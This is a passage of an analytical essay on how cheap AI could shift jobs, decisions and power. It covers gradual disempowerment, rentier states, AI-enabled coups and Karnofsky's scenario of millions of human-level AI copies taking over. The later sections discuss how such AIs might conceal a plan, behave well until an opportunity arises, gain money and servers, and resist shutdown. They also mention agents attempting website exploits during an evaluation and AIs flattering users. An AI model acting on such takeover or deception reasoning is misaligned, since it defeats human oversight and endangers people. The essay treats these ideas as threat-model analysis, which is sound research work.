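Another possible cause is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. *With AI, Headline isn't the story* gives the example of Meta, which has cut nearly 36,000 jobs since 2022. Meta blamed over-hiring for the first cuts, and the article argues that the company is now presenting the same problem as a story about AI. In a memo on its latest cuts, which Rogelberg quotes, Meta said they would help "offset the other investments" it was making. If those investments are largely in AI, people are losing their jobs to help pay for AI, whether or not it can do their work.

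Over-hiring is a plausible explanation for Meta but a weaker one for the ADP data. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, exposed occupations had also returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, and they then fell below it. Still, the two groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present their results as proof that AI caused the decline.

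### Price or ability?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated occupations by what AI can do, or by how often people use Anthropic's Claude for the work, and neither measure includes the price of AI. Since late 2022, AI has become cheaper, more capable and better known at the same time, so the timing of the decline can't separate these causes.

A sudden price cut would be a better test. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, the model's abilities presumably stayed the same. Researchers could compare later hiring at firms that relied on Luna with hiring at similar firms that used other models. They might find little difference, because inference is often a very small part of the cost of a finished task, as it was in OpenAI's GDPval study.

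Price affects which AI models companies choose and how much they let employees use them, as Uber's cap shows. It is unknown whether price has affected how many people they employ.

### If only the price kept falling

All these data come from a period when AI was improving quickly. Customers might behave differently under capped capability, where AI would stop improving at the level of the best humans while prices kept falling. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers spent their savings on better models. If no better models were available, they would have to spend less or use more AI.

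The increase in employers' AI use after a large price drop is hard to predict. If prices fell a hundredfold, employers would use ten times as much AI and spend a tenth as much on it at an elasticity of 0.5, but they would use 166 times as much and spend two thirds more at an elasticity of 1.11. The existing estimates come from small price differences over days, among customers who had already adopted AI, so they could be badly wrong for a change this large. Much of the additional use could also go to work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

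Employment so far is also a poor guide to what happens when AI becomes cheaper than people at new tasks, because a small price cut can be enough to make an employer switch. The steady employment of experienced workers therefore doesn't show that they would keep their jobs if AI became much cheaper.

For the median firm in Ramp's data, though, price is probably not the main obstacle to using more AI. A tenfold price cut would save it about $10 per employee a month, and using ten times as much AI at today's prices would cost only about $100 more. Unreliable results, the need to check them and the effort of reorganizing work are more likely reasons for its low use. A price cut would matter more at a company like Uber, where employees wanted to use more AI than the company was willing to pay for.

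## How could cheap AI concentrate decisions and power?

If AI became cheaper than people at most cognitive work, that work, including decision-making, could move from people and become concentrated in AI systems. Control over those systems could also become concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals.

AI could make most decisions without power becoming concentrated, and the reverse is also possible. If every household, shop and town council let its own AI make nearly all its decisions, people would decide very little, but nobody would control much more than anyone else. If instead one company owned the only AI able to break into any bank's computers, it would have enormous power, even if people still did almost all ordinary work and AI made few of society's decisions.

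### How decisions could move to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

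The process begins with competition. A company that keeps paying people when its rivals use cheaper AI has higher costs, so it loses customers and investors. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, adds an earlier stage where people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it. If the assistant shapes most of what they produce together, decisions can shift toward AI while a person still holds the job.

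When AI takes over work, people lose the skills they would need to take it back. Students have less reason to train for years for a job that AI may do by the time they graduate, and employers have less reason to teach beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found weak hiring of young workers, which could be an early sign of this loss, because people who never get junior jobs can't become experienced supervisors later.

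Human oversight is also an obvious place to save money. In the earlier example of a $240 task, each AI attempt costs $6 for inference and $30 for a person's check, so checking is 83 percent of the cost. If inference became ten times cheaper, checking would be 98 percent, and an employer who wanted to save more would have almost nothing else to cut. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, after which people lose the ability to challenge what the AI does. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved in this direction when its developers began reviewing a smaller share of code changes. It could still return to reviewing more of them, since its staff know how to review code.

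Finally, the state depends less on its citizens. Strikes and refusals to cooperate lose much of their force if the state can collect taxes from AI companies, run its offices with AI and fight with autonomous weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favor it, and a culture full of AI-made content can make further delegation to AI seem normal.

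### Would the owners lose control too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts much of this but doubts that it would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own the companies, land and chips even if their labor were worthless. AI systems don't earn wages, so the income would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition among copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate among some humans. He guesses that, if AI reliably does what people want, a future in which all humans lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

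Defenders of the argument reply that people can legally own something without controlling it. British monarchs once decided how to spend the customs revenue. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government uses it. Owners who don't understand what their AI-run companies are doing could end up in a similar position, and their property rights would depend on a state that AI also runs.

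The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks, because royal power didn't slip away unnoticed. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and an invasion drove out James II. An owner who saw their power slipping away would presumably resist too, and Davidson thinks the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could coordinate to keep control. The counterargument is that each of them might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting AI take over afterward, and that those who refused would fall behind those who accepted.

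It also matters whose instructions a government's AI follows. If it serves the institution, officials may do little but approve its proposals, the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues. An AI that obeys the president personally keeps decisions under human control but moves the country toward dictatorship. Measures to prevent one of these outcomes can therefore lead to the other.

Davidson found one version more plausible than he expected. About 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. The systems never seek power, but they aren't fully honest. Customers prefer them, people come to accept AI using resources for its own purposes, and the minority who object gradually own less of the economy. Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years, as this version requires, because people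 would use AI to fix the problem.

That reply depends partly on superintelligence. Davidson imagines millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment and warning leaders of coming disasters. If AI capability were capped, leaders would have cheap advisers no better than the best human experts, who often disagree or are ignored. But the danger would also be smaller, because people could better understand and check what the AI was doing.

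Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people who lose jobs or status usually organize, vote and protest. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but the opposition might not win, and a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, before most of the work has moved to AI. That also limits Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with problems as they emerge.

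### Should people hand over decisions at all?

Davidson also argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Leaders of AI companies publicly debated this in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also defended human agency.

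Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency. He has also said that people should turn some safety-critical decisions over to AI once it is clearly better at them.

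Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*.

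The dispute is evidence that people building AI take the question seriously, but it concerns systems much smarter than humans. The case for handing over decisions is weaker if AI is only as good as a capable official but much cheaper. Amodei's distinction between legitimacy and efficiency matters more in that case, because the main gain would be lower payroll costs.

### Governments that can live without taxpayers

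*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses more on who controls the AI. It compares a future economy run by AI to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government that taxes its people's earnings has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated and productive citizens pay more tax, but one that lives on oil income can neglect these investments. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies with income from AI would likewise lose their reason to invest in people.

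They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If all other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to grow 3.3-fold to match oil's share in Norway and 23-fold to match its share in Saudi Arabia. They would need to grow less if income taxes shrank at the same time.

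Rentier states treat their citizens very differently, though, so revenue alone can't show whether the curse has taken hold. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, uses the same analogy but lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

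Most published studies in political science find that oil harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil mostly avoided the damage. If the same holds for income from AI, established democracies should handle it better than autocracies.

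The oil analogy has another weakness when applied to cheap AI. Oil makes a state rich because it sells for far more than it costs to extract. If competition kept the price of AI close to the cost of running it, AI companies would earn little extra profit for anyone to tax or hoard, and most of the gain would go to their customers. The full curse requires either AI that is cheap to run but sells at a large markup, or a shortage that enriches the owners of chips, land and energy. Half of the argument does not depend on a markup, however. If cheap AI lowers the ceiling on wages, the state collects less tax from citizens' labor, whoever gets the profits.

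### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that these people's ability to refuse limits what a ruler can do. If AI can do their work, a small group could take or keep power with far fewer willing helpers.

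The price of AI matters a great deal for surveillance. Suppose a government wants to read 10,000 words a day from each of its 10 million citizens. At 250 words a minute, about 830,000 people would have to read for eight hours every day. At $10 an hour, they would cost about $24 billion a year. An AI at Opus 5.5's list price for input could read the same text for about $195 million a year. The government would also not need 830,000 employees who might warn a target, talk to a journalist or refuse to continue.

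An AI company can refuse too, if it finds out what the customer is doing. This makes the company and its staff a new check on governments, but a government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips doesn't need a company's permission.

AI that does only cognitive work could replace a government's analysts, censors and administrators more easily than its troops, because it can't guard a palace or disperse a crowd. Soldiers and police could still refuse orders until robots or drones could replace them, so cheap cognitive labor weakens this check on rulers without removing it.

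### Many sellers, few owners

Customers can buy AI from many companies, and many customers on OpenRouter switched quickly to OpenAI's models during the summer sale. But several companies often sell the same open-weight model, so the number of sellers is a poor guide to how many companies can build a good model.

Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and a handful of others. This description fits the financing and supply of AI better than the development of the best models, since the list includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Both depend on data center owners and chip makers, as Anthropic's huge commitments to pay for compute show, so these suppliers have some power over them.

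Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. Output tokens from Kimi K2.6 cost a fifth as much as those from Opus 5.5 and a tenth as much as those from Fable 5.2. But a model with cheaper tokens may not be an equal substitute. In Chandra and colleagues' physics test, a cheap model from DeepSeek, a developer of open models, solved little more than half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra.

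If AI capability reached a ceiling, other developers could catch up with the leaders. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability kept falling threefold to sixfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues cite, matching a $10 billion training run would cost between $8 million and $120 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more companies and governments could afford that, so a few developers would find it hard to keep control through better models alone. They would keep their lead only if rivals lacked data or skilled staff, or if governments restricted who could train such models.

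Large operators can run a model more cheaply per answer than small ones, even when anyone can download it. In Epoch AI's batching example, a rack of chips would take about two thirds as long to serve one customer as to serve 869 together, so an answer would cost nearly 600 times as much to produce for one customer alone. A town council could download the model for free, but it would probably rent access from a company that fills its racks with other customers' requests.

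Falling prices can spread access to AI while ownership stays concentrated. Suppose five companies own 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and better algorithms make tokens ten times cheaper. A tenant fighting an eviction now gets ten times as much AI help for $20. But every chip also produces ten times as much, so the five companies' chips still produce 80 percent of the world's AI labor.

Whether cheaper AI leaves the tenant better off depends on the task. Understanding a lease takes a certain amount of analysis, which cheaper AI makes affordable. In a lawsuit against one of the five companies, the tenant's chances also depend on how much AI labor the company can use, and a lower price doesn't change that balance. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes making AI available to everyone to prevent concentrated control. This would greatly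 help people who can't afford professional advice. But they would still depend on the chips' owners, who can raise the rent, turn customers away or keep the chips for their own use when a contract ends.

### What another price cut would change

The pressure to replace people depends on how much a rival saves by doing so. Suppose cognitive labor accounts for 30 percent of a company's costs and senior management for 3 percent. The table shows how much lower a rival's total costs would be if it gave that work to AI, at different ratios between the costs of AI and human labor, counting the cost of failures and checking.

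| Work the rival gives to AI | AI costs 30 percent as much | AI costs 3 percent as much | AI costs 0.3 percent as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive work | 21 percent | 29.1 percent | 29.9 percent |
| Senior management only | 2.1 percent | 2.9 percent | 3.0 percent |

Most of the pressure exists once AI costs 30 percent as much as people. Making AI another hundred times cheaper adds less than nine percentage points. Even if AI is free, keeping human managers costs this company at most 3 percent. That could still put a company out of business in an industry with very thin profit margins, but many companies could afford it.

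Price alone gives employers a much stronger reason to replace ordinary staff than to replace the people in charge. Managers may still lose influence because AI prepares decisions faster than they can review them, though this depends on speed rather than price. Cheap AI may also reduce their influence indirectly, by replacing the staff who could tell them whether the AI is right.

Cheap AI labor could concentrate power because it makes mass surveillance affordable and reduces a ruler's need for officials. But a low price is not enough to tell how concentrated control of AI is. Prices may be low because many companies compete, in which case no single seller has much power or profit, or because one dominant company has very low costs.

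### Taxes, reserved jobs, shared ownership and competition

*Position* recommends that governments tax AI tokens soon, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could raise money but would do little to keep people in work. In the $240 example, a 100 percent tax on inference raises the AI's cost per accepted result from $72 to $84. The tax would have to be 1,400 percent to make the AI as expensive as the person. A fixed charge per token would add proportionally more as token prices fall. A charge of $2 per million output tokens adds 10 percent to a $20 price but would double a $2 price.

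A token tax could also deepen the problem that Drago and Laine describe, because a government funded by it would depend on AI companies much as an oil state depends on oil. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such measures can move the problem elsewhere, leaving people who no longer have economic power dependent on the state for their income. They regard taxes and mandatory human oversight mostly as stopgaps.

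Shared ownership would make people less dependent on each year's budget. A fund like Norway's, with $300,000 per person and a return of 3 percent, could pay everyone $9,000 a year. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and a less accountable government could stop the payments. Giving citizens shares in their own names would make that harder, though the courts would still have to enforce their rights.

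Reserving certain roles for people preserves their ability to refuse, which money can't replace. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that law will be a key means of preserving human participation in important decisions when competition pushes against it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or require licenses that let an AI-run company grow only as it proves trustworthy. Falling AI prices increase the reward for evading a legal ban, though they don't weaken the ban directly. A judge could sign whatever the AI drafts, so these roles are worth reserving only if the people in them have the time and training to disagree.

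Antitrust law aims at concentrated control. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman make a similar case for competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, arguing that it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Breaking up a dominant AI company would probably lower its markup and give customers somewhere else to go. But more competition could also speed up the movement of decisions to AI, because it puts companies that keep people at a disadvantage. A company without rivals can afford to have staff check every result, while one of twenty competitors may not.

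A government could reduce this conflict by requiring human review from every competitor, so that nobody gains by dropping it. This requirement is hardest to impose on exporters and armed forces, whose foreign rivals may not follow it, and much easier to impose on courts, tax offices and parliaments, which don't lose their work to cheaper countries.

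## Could many cheap AIs cause a catastrophe if none is smarter than a person?

The loss of human control described so far would happen gradually and without an attack. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes is about a sudden takeover, in which AI systems kill, enslave or confine everybody. Most arguments that this could happen rely on a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates people in ways they can't detect. Karnofsky argues that AIs with ordinary human abilities could also defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them.

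### Three hundred million copies

Creating a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and the developer still has the chips when training ends. Karnofsky took rough figures for both from a report by Ajeya Cotra. Training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications), and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. If the developer spends as much computation on running the model as it spent on training, the number of copies it can run for a year is

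N = C / (r × T)

where C is the computation used in training, r is what one copy needs per second, and T is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10^7. The result is about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

This would be only the starting population. The copies could do paid work and use the income to rent more chips. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky compares the result to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

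The figures were meant for an AI that might arrive around 2036, and the number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy. If better algorithms cut training to 10^27 operations and running a copy still took 10^14 operations a second, the same formula would give only about 300,000 copies. Reducing training compute therefore reduces the initial number of copies in this calculation, although the developer could spend the money it saved on renting chips.

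### From memory shipments to working hours

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes a newer estimate by Epoch AI, which starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory whose supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. The researchers converted projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into an equivalent number of NVIDIA GB300 chips, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

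Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents for frontier models. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Li and Bye round the upper figure down to 700 million and point out that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

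The table adds two single-model estimates from a chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and applies the same factor of 4.2 to Karnofsky's example.

| Estimate | Agents running at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | 300 million | 1.3 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 to 60 million | 130 to 250 million |
| All frontier models considered | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 720 million |
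| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The upper end of the range for frontier models is about five times the lower end, but this difference matters less than it seems to because capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year. At that pace, it would grow fivefold in little more than a year.

The number of agents also depends on how fast each one must write. Artificial Analysis tests how many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro a system can run when each must produce at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. The same chips can run many slow agents or fewer fast ones, so an agent is a less natural unit for counting workers than a person is.

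These figures are for total capacity, and some of the chips will be used for training or not yet installed in a data center. No single developer will control them all. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But even a developer with a tenth of the projected chips could run frontier agents for as many hours as 14 to 72 million full-time employees work, far more people than any company employs.

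The number of hours AIs work also doesn't measure what they accomplish. When Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee. The comparison with workers is fair only if AI work reaches human quality, as premise 1 assumes.

### Fifty dollars for an hour of an agent's time

Li and Bye also estimate that AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if they sold a fifth of this capacity at current prices. This estimate probably refers to Claude Fable 5, because the upper figure is about twice the lower in both the revenue range and the range for that model. If so, a fifth of 60 million agents running for 8,760 hours a year would supply about 105 billion agent-hours. Revenue of $5.3 trillion would then mean a price of about $50 per agent-hour, and the lower figures give almost the same price.

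At $50, an hour of an agent's time costs about what the average US professional earns in hourly wages, and about two thirds of what the professional costs an employer. This is compatible with the evidence that agents complete software tasks for around 3 percent of the human cost, because that percentage is the cost of a finished task, and agents finish tasks quickly. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with freelancers, agents took 88 percent less time, so an hour of an agent's time replaced about eight hours of human work. At that speed, $50 per agent-hour comes to about $6 for each hour of human work, or 8 percent of what a professional costs, before failures and checking. The ratio would fall to 3 percent for an agent that worked 14 times as fast as an engineer who costs $120 an hour.

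Fable 5 is also an expensive model, and the figure of $50 per agent-hour may already be out of date. If it is based on Fable 5's original prices, applying Woolf's estimate of the saving from Fable 5.1's lower price for reused text would reduce it to about $12.50 to $15.

Customers may not want this much AI labor at $50 an hour. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' revenue will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. The price would have to fall to between $10 and $19 per agent-hour for customers to buy the whole fifth of capacity with $1 trillion. The companies could instead leave chips idle or use them for their own research.

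### What more agents can do

Karnofsky's argument infers the danger AIs pose from the size of their population. There is some historical reason for caution about that inference, since colonial governments with better weapons and organization controlled populations hundreds of times larger than their own forces. What a large workforce can accomplish also depends on whether its members can divide up the work.

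Research is hard to divide, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains. A manufacturer who doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery have added only one discovery. Some steps also have to wait for others. If 5 percent of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n agents, the project goes faster by a factor of

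1 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

A hundred agents finish the task 17 times as fast as one agent. A million finish it 20 times as fast, and adding more agents doesn't make it any faster.

Agents also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. In Trammell's model, the effective amount of research therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the methods for using them all at once. If those methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress can become explosive, as simpler models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still becomes explosive, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

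Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. The answer matters even if AI never becomes smarter than people, because Karnofsky expects the AIs to increase their own numbers by researching efficiency, and a limit on parallel research would slow that growth.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more pessimistic about what swarms of agents can do. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones. A simple calculation shows why this could happen. If each agent has an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 agents and 99 percent with 500, so another million would add less than one percentage point. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, adding agents does not help.

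Copies of one model make this worse because they tend to fail in the same way. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Some of Naam's evidence is less convincing. He reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. Taken at face value, these figures imply that ten times as many tokens would bring only about 25 percent more experiments. But AI experiments need chips of their own, so a shortage of chips could explain the small increase just as well as a lack of useful work for the agents. Naam also extrapolates from experiments with small numbers of agents to a billion agents, and acknowledges that he has less data than he would like.

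The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, wonders how much the limits of swarms matter while the models in them keep improving. That doubt doesn't apply if capability is capped at human level, so Naam's objection is stronger here than in its original debate. Smith also mentions that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That result can't settle what a swarm of human-level agents could do, because the model may have been better at mathematics than any person.

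Human organizations are a better precedent. Thousands of engineers, none of them a genius, can together design and build an airliner that no individual could. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AI with general human abilities may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. Groups can also do worse than their members, as *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) points out in reply to similar claims.

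AI organizations might avoid some of the usual problems of human organizations. Trammell notes that new copies can start out knowing everything their colleagues know, can share code and results without years of training, and will presumably not leave to start a rival company. Developers are also working on getting AIs to cooperate, for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate, whereas earlier systems relied mostly on elaborate instructions.

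Much of the danger remains despite the limits on research, because much harmful work is easy to divide. A government that wants to read everyone's messages can assign each agent a different set of citizens to monitor, and no agent has to be brilliant. Armies and bureaucracies have done enormous harm with people of ordinary ability. Large numbers of human-level agents are therefore more worrying as an obedient workforce than as inventors of new weapons.

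### Aims, coordination, means and shutdown

A large number of AIs is dangerous only if somebody or something directs them toward harm. Karnofsky explicitly sets aside whether this would happen and assumes that people, "for some weird reason," keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He therefore argues that such an attack could succeed, without showing that one is likely. Epoch AI has published an incident report on agents that attempted exploits on its website during an outside organization's alignment evaluation. Agents evidently do some things that a website's owners would not want, but a lasting plan to take power would be very different. The AIs are much easier to direct toward harm if a person with harmful aims controls them, because they then only have to follow instructions.

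The agents would also have to act together. Copies of one model might well share aims, but models from rival companies may not. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and countries offers no protection if their AIs all side with one another against people. This is true by definition, but the AIs would then have to coordinate across rival companies and countries.

Large numbers of AIs also make secrecy harder. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, a million copies have a 63 percent chance of revealing it, and five million have a 99 percent chance. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they see an opportunity, as revolutionaries often do, and doubts that scattered incidents would persuade the world to stop using AI. His doubt is plausible for a single theft or lie, but evidence of a plan shared by millions of AIs would probably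 alarm people much more. However, the copies' chances of revealing the plan may not be independent. If they all hide it equally well, adding more copies may hardly increase the risk of exposure.

Software also needs some way to act on the physical world. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could earn money, recruit or threaten people, and have those people rent servers and property for them. They might also gain control of robots and weapons that armies had already handed to AI. If no AI is smarter than a person, each of these steps would be about as hard as for a well-run human organization, and building factories or equipment would still take time. The AIs' access matters more here than their number, since a few that already run a weapons system may be more dangerous than a million that answer customers' emails.

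Finally, people would have to be unable to switch the agents off. Karnofsky thinks a hostile population of AIs would need a protected "headquarters," and that even a small site could house a great many. At the 22 watts per agent estimated earlier, a million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 22 megawatts, which a single industrial site could use without attracting much attention. Epoch AI's projected chips can run 32 to 63 times as many copies of that model as of Claude Fable 5, so a million agents of Fable 5's kind would need roughly 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. People could easily find and disconnect a site that large, unless it looked like an ordinary data center doing ordinary work.

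Dependence on AI is a bigger obstacle to shutting it down than concealment. If AI ran a country's payments, deliveries and hospitals, switching it off would stop those services. Officials who were only 10 percent sure of an attack might reasonably hesitate. The more work people had given to AI, the more certain officials would need to be of an attack before switching it off.

### Cheap checking and cheap defense

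Cheap AI also gives defenders more workers. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, sees concentrated power as the greatest risk and argues that wide access to AI helps people defend critical infrastructure. On this view, a fall in price could leave the balance between attack and defense unchanged, or even shift it toward defense.

Cheaper AI could make society safer or less safe, depending largely on whether the AI checkers make independent mistakes. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, defenders run ten checks on each, and each check misses half the attempts. If the misses are independent, about one attempt gets through (1,000 / 2^10). When AI becomes ten times cheaper, attackers can afford 10,000 attempts and defenders can afford a hundred checks on each, so almost nothing gets through. But if the checkers are copies that all miss the same attempts, extra checks don't help, and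 500 attempts get through at the old price and 5,000 at the new one.

Real checkers fall somewhere in between, and defenders can make them more independent by combining models from different developers with ordinary software tests and some human review. A market with many developers makes this easier, which supports Naam's case for wide access. Using several models is also affordable, since ten AI checks at the $3 each assumed earlier cost as much as one check by a person.

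This defense fails in Karnofsky's scenario if the checkers are on the attackers' side. Defenders also have to act on what they learn, and a cheap agent that finds a fault in a power grid can't replace the faulty equipment. Physical protection and emergency supplies still cost as much as before. An attacker may need none of these, so cheap cognitive labor can help attackers more than defenders where the defense is mostly physical.

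Epoch AI's data, to which Stewart links, show that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but the data cover only a few months and one kind of harm, and Anthropic's safeguards may have kept attackers from using the model. The data are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could run an equally capable model.

### Would AI at human prices be enough for a takeover?

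If AI matched human quality and speed but cost $74 an hour, as much as the average US professional, running Karnofsky's 300 million copies for a year would cost about $194 trillion, well over the world's annual economic output. Even at $50 per agent-hour, it would cost $131 trillion. A takeover by sheer numbers therefore requires AI to be much cheaper than people, and cheaper than frontier agents appear to have been in October 2026. The owner of the chips pays less than the list price, but the number of copies they can run still depends on how many chips each copy needs.

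A takeover that relied on access would not require low prices. For $6.5 billion a year, a government could run 10,000 of these $74-an-hour agents nonstop and get the working hours of 42,000 full-time employees. Many governments already employ more people than that, but the agents would never refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a ruler planning a coup might pay human wages for that.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people have created very few AIs. A single AI might break into some servers, copy itself, earn money through human allies and rent more computing power. Its population can grow this way only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. If a copy cost as much as a human worker, there would be no surplus. At 3 percent of the human cost, the pay for one hour of human-quality work would buy about 33 more hours, at least until the AI ran out of customers or chips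 to rent. An AI that stole its computing power would pay nothing for it, but the more hardware each copy required, the more machines it would need to steal.

AIs therefore have to be cheap for a takeover that relies on numbers, but not for one that relies on access to weapons or other critical systems. Cheapness isn't enough for either kind, because cheap AIs that have harmless aims, or that people can switch off, pose no such threat. Where the other conditions hold, though, it can greatly increase the danger. If better software lets each chip run ten times as many agents, the possible population grows tenfold, and so does the amount of work that can be divided among them. If the price falls only because sellers take a smaller markup, chips that are already fully used can't run any more agents.

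### Would it be enough for a slow loss of control?

If AI cost as much as the staff it replaced and was no better at the work, a company would save nothing on wages by switching. Some companies would switch anyway to get faster answers or to avoid managing people, and rivals might have to match their speed. But most of the competitive pressure described in the previous section would be missing. Some cost advantage over people is therefore close to necessary for the scenario in which competition moves decisions to AI throughout the economy.

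AI's cost advantage doesn't have to be large to create pressure for gradual replacement. In the earlier example of a company's costs, the company got most of the possible saving once AI cost 30 percent as much as people. Once AI is clearly cheaper than people, greater efficiency adds little to that pressure, but it keeps increasing the number of AIs that could take part in a sudden attack.

Rulers who use AI to stop depending on officials need less of a cost advantage than companies do, because they also want obedience. In the surveillance example, human readers would cost a country $24 billion a year. A rich autocracy could pay that much for AI agents if they were more reliable than people. At $195 million, poorer and less determined governments could use them too.

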